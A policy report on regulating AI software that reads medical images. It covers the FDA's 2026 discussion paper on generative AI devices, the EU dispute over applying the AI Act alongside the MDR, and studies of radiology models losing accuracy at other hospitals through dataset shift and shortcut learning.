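Regulators have already cleared other foundation-model products. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, for example, only marks suspicious areas, so the ordinary tests of sensitivity and false marks still work. A product with a fixed output can also cover many findings. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) mentions cleared software that triages 14 conditions from one CT scan. Testing becomes difficult when the software writes free text.

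Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a non-imaging product from the company UpDoc that Innolitics calls "LLM-enabled". Innolitics also describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, so Innolitics and the FDA probably differ over what counts as generative.

One company has separated writing the report from reading the image. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes its tool, on sale since June, which takes findings from whichever AI models a practice has chosen and writes them into the radiologist's template. It is unclear whether a tool that only does the writing is a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the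 FDA's paper does not settle such cases.

### What the FDA published

The paper is 30 pages long and contains 26 questions. The FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not draft or final guidance, proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations for makers' future submissions. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

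The FDA would begin by assessing risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information without pointing to any action, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising a patient how to adjust an insulin dose carries a lot, even though the software only supplies information in both cases.

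Imaging products that used generative AI might fall on the axes roughly like this:

| Product | Independence | Harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a child's bone age for a radiologist | Low: information only | Usually limited |
| Drafts a chest X-ray report for a radiologist to edit and sign | Low to middle: information, sometimes with advice on what to do next | Severe if the report misses a cancer or a collapsed lung |
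| Issues reports on normal mammograms with no radiologist | Highest: acts alone | Severe if a cancer goes untreated until the next screening |

The last row is not hypothetical in Europe, where Vara won certification for such a product in September 2026, according to Blake.

The middle row is hard to classify because a single draft can sit at several points on the scale. It can give information ("There is a 7 mm nodule in the right upper lobe") or direct action ("Follow-up CT in six months"). According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA would judge this by substance, so a maker could not lower its risk rating just by avoiding words like "recommend".

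The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that the FDA gives no firm criteria for placing a device on either, so two makers could describe the same product differently. The Chamber also worries that the rules would change sharply at each boundary, tempting companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. Covington adds that the FDA doesn't explain how the grid relates to classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of it would require. A maker of report-drafting software can therefore work out roughly where its product belongs on the grid but not what the FDA would require of it.

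### The exam

Examiners test medical students on a sample of core skills rather than every case they might meet, then watch them work. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" assessment of AI. It would begin with benchmarking, which means running the software through standard tests without live patients. The maker would test the finished product as hospitals will use it, not just the foundation model.

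Innolitics lists ten elements that a benchmark could cover, and a maker would choose those that suit its device. For software that drafts chest X-ray reports, the tester might check whether drafts present a life-threatening finding prominently enough, and whether the software declines an abdominal film sent by mistake. Declining too often would also count as a failure, as would drawing a firm conclusion from an ambiguous shadow. The tester would run the same image many times to see how much the drafts vary, and compare results across patient groups.

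The maker would fix the scoring rules and the pass marks beforehand. The graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the foundation model's developer, even if they are language models. Innolitics favours such automated graders because they are cheap. In its example, people would grade 1,000 reports to train the grader, which would then grade the other 9,000. The danger is that the grader may miss the same errors the software makes. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, recommend using a grader from a different family of models. This should help, though two models that learned from similar radiology reports may still share errors.

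The FDA also asks whether independent third parties could keep the test data and run parts of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The assessment would then be close to what Larson and his co-authors proposed in 2020, except that it would cover broad skills instead of tasks with fixed definitions.

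### Confirmation in the clinic

Because a benchmark may not predict how software performs in real use, the maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five ways to do this, from least to most rigorous. One of them, conversations with actors who play patients, has little relevance to drafting reports.

- In a retrospective evaluation, the software drafts reports on old cases, and testers compare them with what doctors later found.
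- In "shadow deployment", the software runs silently on new cases, as it does in a hospital's local test.
- In clinician adjudication, doctors review the software's output on real cases and judge whether it is acceptable.
- In a prospective study, doctors use the software on current patients, and researchers measure what happens.

The FDA suggests that some devices could do without a prospective study. For report drafting, that would leave a large gap in the evidence. A radiologist who starts from a draft may look at the image differently from one who starts with a blank page, and may overlook whatever the draft omits. Silent use cannot reveal this because the radiologist doesn't see the draft. A maker that wants to avoid a prospective study should at least run a reader study with and without the drafts.

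### How good is good enough

The FDA suggests comparing a generative device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports. Depending on the intended use, the clinicians could be compared with the software alone or with a doctor and the software working together, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

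Comparing AI with radiologists makes sense because radiologists' own reports are far from perfect. In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno et al., 2024), a panel of radiologists assessed chest X-ray reports by Google's Flamingo-CXR model alongside reports by doctors. Outside intensive care, both reports contained a clinically significant error in 24.8% of cases, only the model's did in 22.8%, and only the doctor's did in 14.0%. The model's error rate was therefore about 48%, and the doctors' about 39%. Figures that high suggest a strict panel, so the gap between the two is more informative than either number. The doctors would also have failed a fixed limit of 10%. Flamingo-CXR is also an old model, and its results are weak evidence about the products now before the FDA.

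In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied AI drafts in live use at an American academic health system. Radiologists took an average of 160 seconds to document an X-ray with a draft and 189 seconds without. Other doctors reviewed 800 of the X-ray reports and found no difference in clinical accuracy. That is encouraging, but a modest difference can go undetected in a sample of that size. If 5% of the reports in each half, with and without drafts, had a serious error, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about three percentage points either way.

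People close to the industry have claimed better accuracy. In a December 2026 interview, Nina Kottler, who has led clinical AI work at Radiology Partners, discussed research in which pre-drafted CT and X-ray reports improved detection and efficiency (Diagnostic Imaging, *Generative AI in Radiology*, 2026).

Matching the median doctor on average may not be enough, though. A model's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one radiologist's patients. Rare errors are also hard to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous fabrication, a maker would need about 3,000 drafts in a row without one. The FDA concedes that some of its suggested study designs may be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness, and asks how makers should choose their sample sizes.

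### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The agency is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if its maker monitors it more closely after sale. This resembles what Harrison.ai asked for in its petition, except that the FDA would still review each product first.

Monitoring could include repeating the benchmark at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift. Repeating the benchmark would show whether the model had changed, for instance after an update to the foundation model. The clinicians' review might reveal changes in a hospital's patients or scanners, which the benchmark would miss because its test images stay the same. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the supervising, and recognises that someone would have to evaluate those agents too.

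Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. A study before sale captures one version of the software on one group of patients, and a start-up has to pay for the study before it has any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells regulatory and engineering services to makers of these products, but its argument is somewhat persuasive for software that will change often. The weakness is that errors can harm patients before monitoring discovers them, and by then the maker has sales to protect.

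Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the trade will happen. The FDA has said that data gathered after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, while the premarket ones seem to fit existing processes. If she is right, the FDA should get those powers first. Otherwise it would give up evidence it can demand now for evidence it might not be able to demand later, which is roughly the problem that stalled its Pre-Cert pilot.

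### Master files for foundation models

The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to help it learn more about the models these products are built on. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the agency, and device makers could refer to it in their submissions with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to the files a maker of gel capsules can submit to the FDA, which let drug companies use the capsules without learning the recipe.

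A file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, and its results for different groups of patients, and include a promise to give notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

The promise to give notice of updates may be the most valuable part. A change control plan can't cover another company's unforeseen updates, so a device maker at least needs to hear about them. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small market for a large AI company. Device makers may be better protected by contracts that keep the model at a fixed version until they have tested the next one.

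### Objections to the exam

The comparison with doctors has a basic weakness. Exams work for people because someone who has one skill tends to have the related ones. A radiologist who can recognise a collapsed lung on 20 films will almost certainly recognise one on a film from a different machine, and won't describe a previous scan that doesn't exist. Examiners can leave a great deal untested because they know how doctors generalise. They know much less about how software generalises, and a model may pass hard questions and then fail on something no doctor would get wrong.

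Medical educators don't trust exams alone, which is why doctors spend years under supervision. The FDA addresses this problem in AI testing by adding repeated runs, altered inputs and clinical confirmation. The objection to relying on exams weakens as these checks get more demanding, but it is a good reason not to let a high benchmark score replace them. The Chamber of Commerce would drop the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability, and would test specific tasks under the conditions of intended use. That seems sensible for report drafting, since the task is at least easy to name.

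Lenz raises a more practical problem. A device maker normally derives its pass marks from the design requirements for its product, and the FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for software whose output varies. She thinks this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing. She also regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. That complaint is minor, but the lack of guidance on requirements is serious because, without an agreed way to count errors in a report, two makers could both claim that 95% of their drafts were acceptable and mean quite different things.

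A model can also score well because test questions and their answers leaked into its training data. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, conclude that fixed benchmarks are a necessary starting point but cannot validate real-world performance. The risk of leakage is acute in radiology because researchers train on the same few public collections of chest X-rays, and a device maker may be unable to check whether its foundation model was trained on them. Secret test sets, which independent evaluators already use, would largely solve this problem if someone paid to keep them updated.

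The last objection is legal. In the United States, individual states, not the FDA, license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and foresee confusion between regulators. The worry looks overstated for a draft that a radiologist edits and signs, since a licensed doctor remains responsible and the FDA would only be deciding whether a device is fit for sale. The objection is stronger for software that issues reports by itself, because a state could claim that the software was practising medicine without a licence, whatever the FDA had decided.

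### The responses

The FDA asked anyone with an interest to respond by 19 October 2026. It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients and healthcare providers as well as companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*. Elad Walach, chief executive of the device maker Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical.

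Guidance could take a while. Covington notes that the FDA's key guidance on AI devices came years after its 2019 discussion paper. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, authorising its first change control plans as early as 2020. It may do the same for AI that drafts reports. No authorised report-drafting device exists to serve as a predicate, so the first one will probably need the De Novo route, and the special controls the FDA writes for it would bind every similar product later.

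## Should general AI law be added to device law? The European dispute

The FDA is trying to fit AI into the device law it already has. In 2024 the European Union instead passed the AI Act, a general law that covers AI in fields from hiring to policing, and applied it to medical devices. Once the Act's main duties for devices begin in August 2028, image-reading software would have to comply with both the Act and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Makers want only the MDR to apply to them directly, and they may get that change before then.

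### Why imaging software counts as high-risk

The Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), AI that is itself a product is high-risk if a law listed in Section A of Annex I covers it and requires an outside body to assess it. The MDR is one of those laws, and it generally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic imaging software, which makes that software high-risk. A class I product that its maker certifies alone is not high-risk under this rule.

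AI built into a larger device, such as a scanner, is also covered if it is a "safety component". A 2026 amendment narrowed that term. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, AI that only assists users or optimises performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure would create no health or safety risk. This might exempt a feature that organises a scanner's archive, but it should not exempt software that looks for tumours.

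### What the Act would add

| | AI Act | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and bias | Makers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and reduce bias | No specific rule on training data, but the clinical evidence must fit the patients the device is for |
| Logging | Software must record events automatically, and makers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months | No specific rule |
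| Human oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the software | Makers must reduce the risk of user error |
| Accuracy and robustness | Accuracy must be "appropriate" throughout the product's life, and the software must withstand errors and attacks | Software must perform reliably for its intended use and be secure |
| Hospitals as users | They must oversee and monitor the software, and report serious incidents | No comparable set of duties |

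The laws overlap most on accuracy, since a notified body already examines the clinical evidence that a product works. The Act also requires the maker to declare accuracy figures in the instructions. If the software keeps learning in use, the maker must limit the risk that the software's biased outputs become its next training data. Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity.

They differ more on training data. Suppose a maker tests mammography software on 1,000 women with cancer, 100 of whom have dense breasts, which are harder to read. The software finds 72% of the cancers in those 100 women and 92% in the other 900, so its overall sensitivity is 90%. Under the MDR, the notified body should check that the evidence covers all the women the product is for, and a careful one would notice the lower sensitivity for women with dense breasts.

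The AI Act would have required the maker to start earlier, by documenting where its training images came from and how people labelled them, looking for gaps, and acting on any bias likely to harm patients or lead to discrimination. EU privacy law otherwise makes it difficult to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but the Act allows this under strict safeguards. The Act does not set a maximum acceptable difference between groups, so the 72% might still be acceptable.

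Logs would provide the auditability that Larson and his co-authors asked for. Many makers probably keep such records already, so this duty may add little work.

To support human oversight, the Act requires makers to design software so that users can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer against one's better judgement. The German Medical Association (2026) argues that physicians must be able to oversee the whole process of diagnosis and cannot delegate this task to AI. The Act is more flexible, because it requires oversight to match the software's risk and autonomy. It probably would not rule out a product that reports normal mammograms by itself, provided someone could monitor it and switch it off.

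The Act calls an organisation that uses AI a "deployer". Under Article 26, a hospital would have to follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and make sure that the images it supplies suit the product's purpose. It could not simply run software designed for adult chest X-rays on children's X-rays. Supporters of local testing also want hospitals to measure a product's accuracy on their own patients before they start using it, which Article 26 does not require.

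The MDR has no concept of a deployer, as the German Medical Association points out. National law fills part of the gap in some countries. In Germany, for example, an ordinance requires people who operate medical devices to have suitable training or experience.

### The proposal to move devices

The MDR reform that would introduce change control plans would also change how the AI Act applies to devices. The European Commission proposed the reform on 16 December 2025, after an evaluation found that the existing rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

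The reform would move the MDR from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which lists laws on products such as cars and aircraft. AI in those products can still be classed as "high-risk", but the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it directly. Instead, the EU has to build similar requirements into each sector's rules. The Commission says it wants to prevent overlaps, according to the text quoted by the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026).

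The Commission would be able to add AI requirements to the MDR later through delegated acts, which are rules that a law empowers it to adopt itself. It would have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but would not have to copy them.

### The case for device law alone

MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the MDR is already rigorous and that adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar". The association believes the extra layer only creates paperwork and risks slowing patients' access to new technology. It still wants AI requirements, but applied through the MDR, with one assessment per product.

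In October 2026 six organisations jointly asked Parliament and the member states for a single regulatory route, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Dispositivi medici con AI. Sei organizzazioni europee chiedono un unico percorso regolatorio* (2026). Most were trade associations, including COCIR, which represents makers of imaging equipment, but ESTRO, a professional society for radiotherapy, also joined the request.

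BVMed, the German device makers' association, went further in *Simplification* (2025), warning that many established and safe devices could disappear from the EU market. Europe's experience with the MDR makes this worry reasonable. In a June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), the Council of the European Union notes that some critical devices ran short or were withdrawn once the MDR applied, and that the EU extended the transition periods several times. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) also complains that certification is too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and devices that hospitals develop themselves.

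This is good evidence that European device rules can keep useful products from patients, but much weaker evidence about how much the AI Act would add, because the Act's high-risk duties have never applied to a medical device.

### The case for keeping both laws

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by three academics, makes the opposite case. It argues that device law was built to assess safety and performance and does not fully address biased training data, lack of transparency or unequal outcomes between patient groups. It also stresses that many risks arise when hospitals use a product, while the MDR mainly regulates its manufacturer.

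They argue that makers can comply with both laws through one procedure. The AI Act lets a maker put its AI documentation into the file it already prepares for the MDR, and the notified body can assess both together. The Act also limits double reporting by requiring makers of medical devices to report serious incidents under it only when these involve breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are still reported under the MDR.

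This answers the complaint about duplicate procedures fairly well, but the notified body would have more to check and would need staff who understand machine learning. The 2026 amendment helps a little. White & Case reports that it lets a certifier apply once to work under both laws, and lets some existing notified bodies assess high-risk AI while they wait for formal designation.

The TÜV association also wants devices to stay under the Act. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September against a "sector exit" for medical devices. TÜV-Verband's *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2024), its entry in the German lobbying register, lists independent third-party testing among its aims. The association represents certifiers, who earn fees from the checks it defends. MedTech Europe's members pay those fees, so they have the opposite stake.

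Doctors' organisations have less money at stake, but they have an interest in keeping doctors in charge. In CPME's *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices* (2026), the committee's president, Ole Johan Bakke, warned that losing safeguards such as human oversight could erode doctors' trust and slow the uptake of AI as a result.

Radiologists have been more guarded. In March 2026, the European Society of Radiology (ESR) responded to an earlier Commission proposal to adjust the AI Act. According to ESR's *Policy Topics*, the response welcomed the Commission's efforts and raised several points about safe and effective use, particularly in imaging. The summary includes no position on whether devices should remain subject to the Act's direct duties.

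The critics are most convincing on the details of the Commission's plan. The German Medical Association objects that "taken into account" leaves room to weaken the requirements. The phrase also refers only to the part of the Act on how makers design and document AI, so it leaves out the duties on hospitals. The Commission's new power may not let it restore those duties, because that power covers only requirements for devices. If devices left the Act before the new MDR rules were ready, neither set of AI requirements would apply in the meantime.

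The association suggests copying the Act's requirements, including the duties on hospitals, into the MDR. This would give makers the single law they want while keeping the safeguards for doctors. The industry should find this acceptable if duplication is its main objection. If makers also think the Act's duties on data or logging are too heavy, they would still dispute the content of the rules.

### Two bills with different answers

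The EU has been dealing with this question in two bills. The Commission proposed the first, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, four weeks before the MDR proposal. It would have delayed the high-risk duties but kept devices under the Act.

Parliament wanted to go further and integrate the AI requirements fully into sector laws, according to MedTech Europe (2026). It adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both laws for devices. Negotiations broke down on 28 April, according to MedTech Europe, but the two sides reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May. The Council prevailed on medical devices, but the deal exempted machinery after pressure from Germany.

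The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It keeps medical devices under both laws and delays their high-risk duties until 2 August 2028. The original Act had set 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, so makers gained one year, though BVMed had asked for at least two.

The amendment also lets the Commission limit the Act's application where a sector's own law contains equivalent AI requirements, but that power will be of little use for imaging software until the MDR contains them.

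Products already on sale when the duties begin will generally have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to launch before August 2028 and then leave the model unchanged, even if it needs retraining. Change control plans are supposed to remove that kind of incentive.

The second bill, the MDR reform, could still undo the May deal. The Council's progress report shows that by June several member states supported the Commission's plan to limit how far the Act applies to devices, although some wanted stronger provisions for AI requirements in the MDR.

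Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely retained the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband criticised the outcome the same day, warning that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The committee therefore probably kept the move to Section B, though it may have attached conditions.

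Parliament had not held a plenary vote by 5 December. In June it was aiming to vote in early 2027. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that a vote would take place in December, but this may refer to the committee's vote. After the plenary vote, Parliament still has to agree on a final text with the member states.

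If that text keeps the move and takes effect before August 2028, the Act's high-risk duties will never apply directly to image-reading software. If it takes effect later, makers may spend money preparing for duties that last only a few months. Hospitals face the same uncertainty about staff training and monitoring, though they have good reasons to do both anyway.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates image-reading software under device law and is using trials to help decide what to change.

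In 2024 the MHRA started the AI Airlock, in which makers work through difficult regulatory questions with the agency and other experts. The first projects included a Philips tool that uses generative AI to write radiology report summaries, and a service from Newton's Tree that monitors AI tools in hospitals for declining performance. The Airlock does not authorise products for sale. The regulator can use it to learn which kinds of evidence are practical to collect, but not how a typical maker behaves, because the participants are a handful of volunteers.

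A national commission has also made recommendations for a future framework in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September. The government would have to change the law to make any new duties binding.

Britain can adapt its device rules without reconciling them with a general AI law, and it does not need such a law to put duties on hospitals. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 already requires health organisations to manage the clinical risks of the IT systems they install. But Britain accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so the outcome of the EU dispute will affect many of the products in its hospitals.

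## Does accuracy carry over from one hospital to another?

Every scheme described so far relies on tests at a few hospitals to predict how software will perform at many others. If accuracy usually carries over, a regulator can do most of the evaluation once, and hospitals mainly have to check that they have installed the product correctly. If it often doesn't, authorisation is much weaker evidence that the software will be accurate at a particular hospital, and hospitals have to do more of the testing themselves.

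### How a model can learn the hospital instead of the disease

Some loss of accuracy at a new hospital is ordinary dataset shift, caused by different scanners, settings and patients.

Shortcut learning is harder to spot. During training, a model picks up any pattern that helps separate diseased images from healthy ones, whether or not it has anything to do with disease. Suppose a developer collects chest X-rays from one hospital with many pneumonia patients and another with few, and technicians at the two hospitals use different metal markers to show the patient's left or right side. In the training data, the first hospital's marker predicts pneumonia. A model that relies on it will also do well on test images from the same two hospitals, because they carry the same markers, but the marker won't help it at a third hospital.

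Some shortcuts work at almost every hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) mention in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that many X-rays of pneumothorax in a public collection also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax. It might then score well at many hospitals but miss the condition in patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet.

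### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and his co-authors knew of no earlier study of whether neural networks for radiology work on images from other hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on images not used to train it. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

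| Source of training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The models trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai each did worse on the other hospital's images than on images from their own. Neither did significantly worse on images from Indiana, but those included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate drop in accuracy.

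The model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test set of NIH and Mount Sinai images, far higher than at either hospital alone. This was because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without checking any of them for pneumonia, would have achieved an AUC of 0.861.

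Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. The metal markers helped but weren't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The clues may have included differences in how the hospitals processed or compressed their images.

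The researchers then checked whether a pneumonia model would exploit such clues. They built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the model's AUC was 0.739 on pooled images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images, which represent the developer's own test, but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the most convincing part of the study because the researchers changed little except where the cases came from.

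Training and testing within one hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a neural network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so a model could use differences between the machines' images to help predict pneumonia.

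These losses are a poor guide to how much accuracy products on sale now would lose. The researchers shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes fine detail, and the single-hospital models were mediocre even on images from their own hospital. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so some of the apparent loss may reflect differences in how the hospitals labeled pneumonia. But the probabilities from a model trained at one hospital were badly wrong at the other, so a product with a fixed threshold could have done worse than the AUC suggests.

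### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Two years later, during the pandemic, developers built many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. Many developers had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so any difference between the sources would separate the two groups perfectly.

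The first training set combined 408 COVID-19 images, collected largely from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 other images from NIH. The model trained on it had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from Valencia in Spain. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the model lost about half of its ability to tell the patients apart. A second model, trained on the Valencia images, seemed less likely to have this problem because its COVID-19 and other images came from the same region, but its AUC fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70.

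The researchers used heat maps to show which parts of an image most affected the result. These often highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image and other areas that radiologists don't normally check for COVID-19. Heat maps are inexact, so the researchers also edited the images. When they replaced the marker on an X-ray with one typical of the source of the COVID-19 images, the model's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 rose. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the estimate.

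Some of the shortcuts, including clues from how the patient was positioned, also worked on images from the other source. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that external validation alone may not expose a bad model, and want developers to examine what a model relies on before anyone uses it in a clinic. Editing the images seems the better way to check, because it tests directly whether an irrelevant feature changes the answer. A regulator could ask for such tests when something in the images, such as a chest tube, is an obvious possible shortcut, but the tests can't rule out shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

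The COVID-19 training data were close to the worst possible. A maker that follows the FDA's advice on data should avoid such an extreme case, but could easily create a milder one by accident. If it adds extra cancer cases from a specialist centre to its test set and takes most of its healthy scans from a screening clinic, the software can score well partly by recognising where each scan was taken.

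### How common the losses are

The best-known estimate comes from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022). It covers 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested a total of 86 algorithms on both internal and external images. Of those algorithms, 70 (81%) were at least slightly less accurate on the external images. Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the full breakdown in percentages, from which the counts below are calculated.

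| Change in AUC on external images | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 | 24.4% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24.4% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 | 46.5% |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3.5% |
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 | 1.1% |

The 24% is the share of algorithms that had a large loss on external data, not the size of any loss. Later writers sometimes misquote it. Soliman, for example, describes losses on external data as "sometimes as high as 24%", then gives the figures correctly two sentences later. The review doesn't support telling a hospital to expect a product to be 24% less accurate than advertised. The most likely result was little change, with about a one in four chance of a large loss.

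There were 21 large losses and only one large gain. Chance can't explain this pattern, because small test sets would produce large gains about as often as large losses. Part of the drop may come from inflated internal scores, since developers tend to pick the version of a model that does best on their own images. The one large gain came from a public set of breast ultrasound images that, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, consisted of very straightforward examples.

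Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies that predicted which algorithms would lose accuracy at other hospitals. Surprisingly, even the number of hospitals that supplied training images made no significant difference, though with only 86 very different algorithms, the review could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, a maker can't treat a large and varied training set as proof that its product will work elsewhere.

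### Tests of newer and commercial products

The review covers algorithms published up to early 2021, and the accuracy of products on sale in 2026 may carry over better. To find out, researchers would need to run each product at many hospitals, using the threshold its maker supplies, and report each hospital's results separately.

In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, a CE-marked product from the Istanbul company HeviAI, at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. None of the images had been used to develop the product. All 940 patients had a CT scan soon before or after their X-ray, which gave the researchers a better reference standard than the X-ray alone. Sensitivity was 90% for pneumothorax, 84% for fluid around the lungs and 64% for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung).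 Specificity ranged from 82% to 98% across seven findings.

These are useful levels of accuracy on unfamiliar images, although the researchers counted only abnormalities they judged visible on the X-ray. The study provides much weaker evidence about differences between hospitals. It included 21 cases of pneumothorax, or about five per hospital, so one extra miss would lower a typical hospital's sensitivity by about 20 percentage points. Basar and colleagues sensibly treat their comparison of the four hospitals as exploratory.

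There is more evidence on software that detects bleeding in the brain. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports an average sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% for commercial systems, compared with 89% and 93% for research algorithms. The confidence intervals overlap, so the commercial systems may not be better. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that sensitivity ranged from 68% to 100%, and that accuracy was lower in prospective studies than in retrospective ones. In one study it covers, the software failed to process 5.5% of the scans that showed a bleed.

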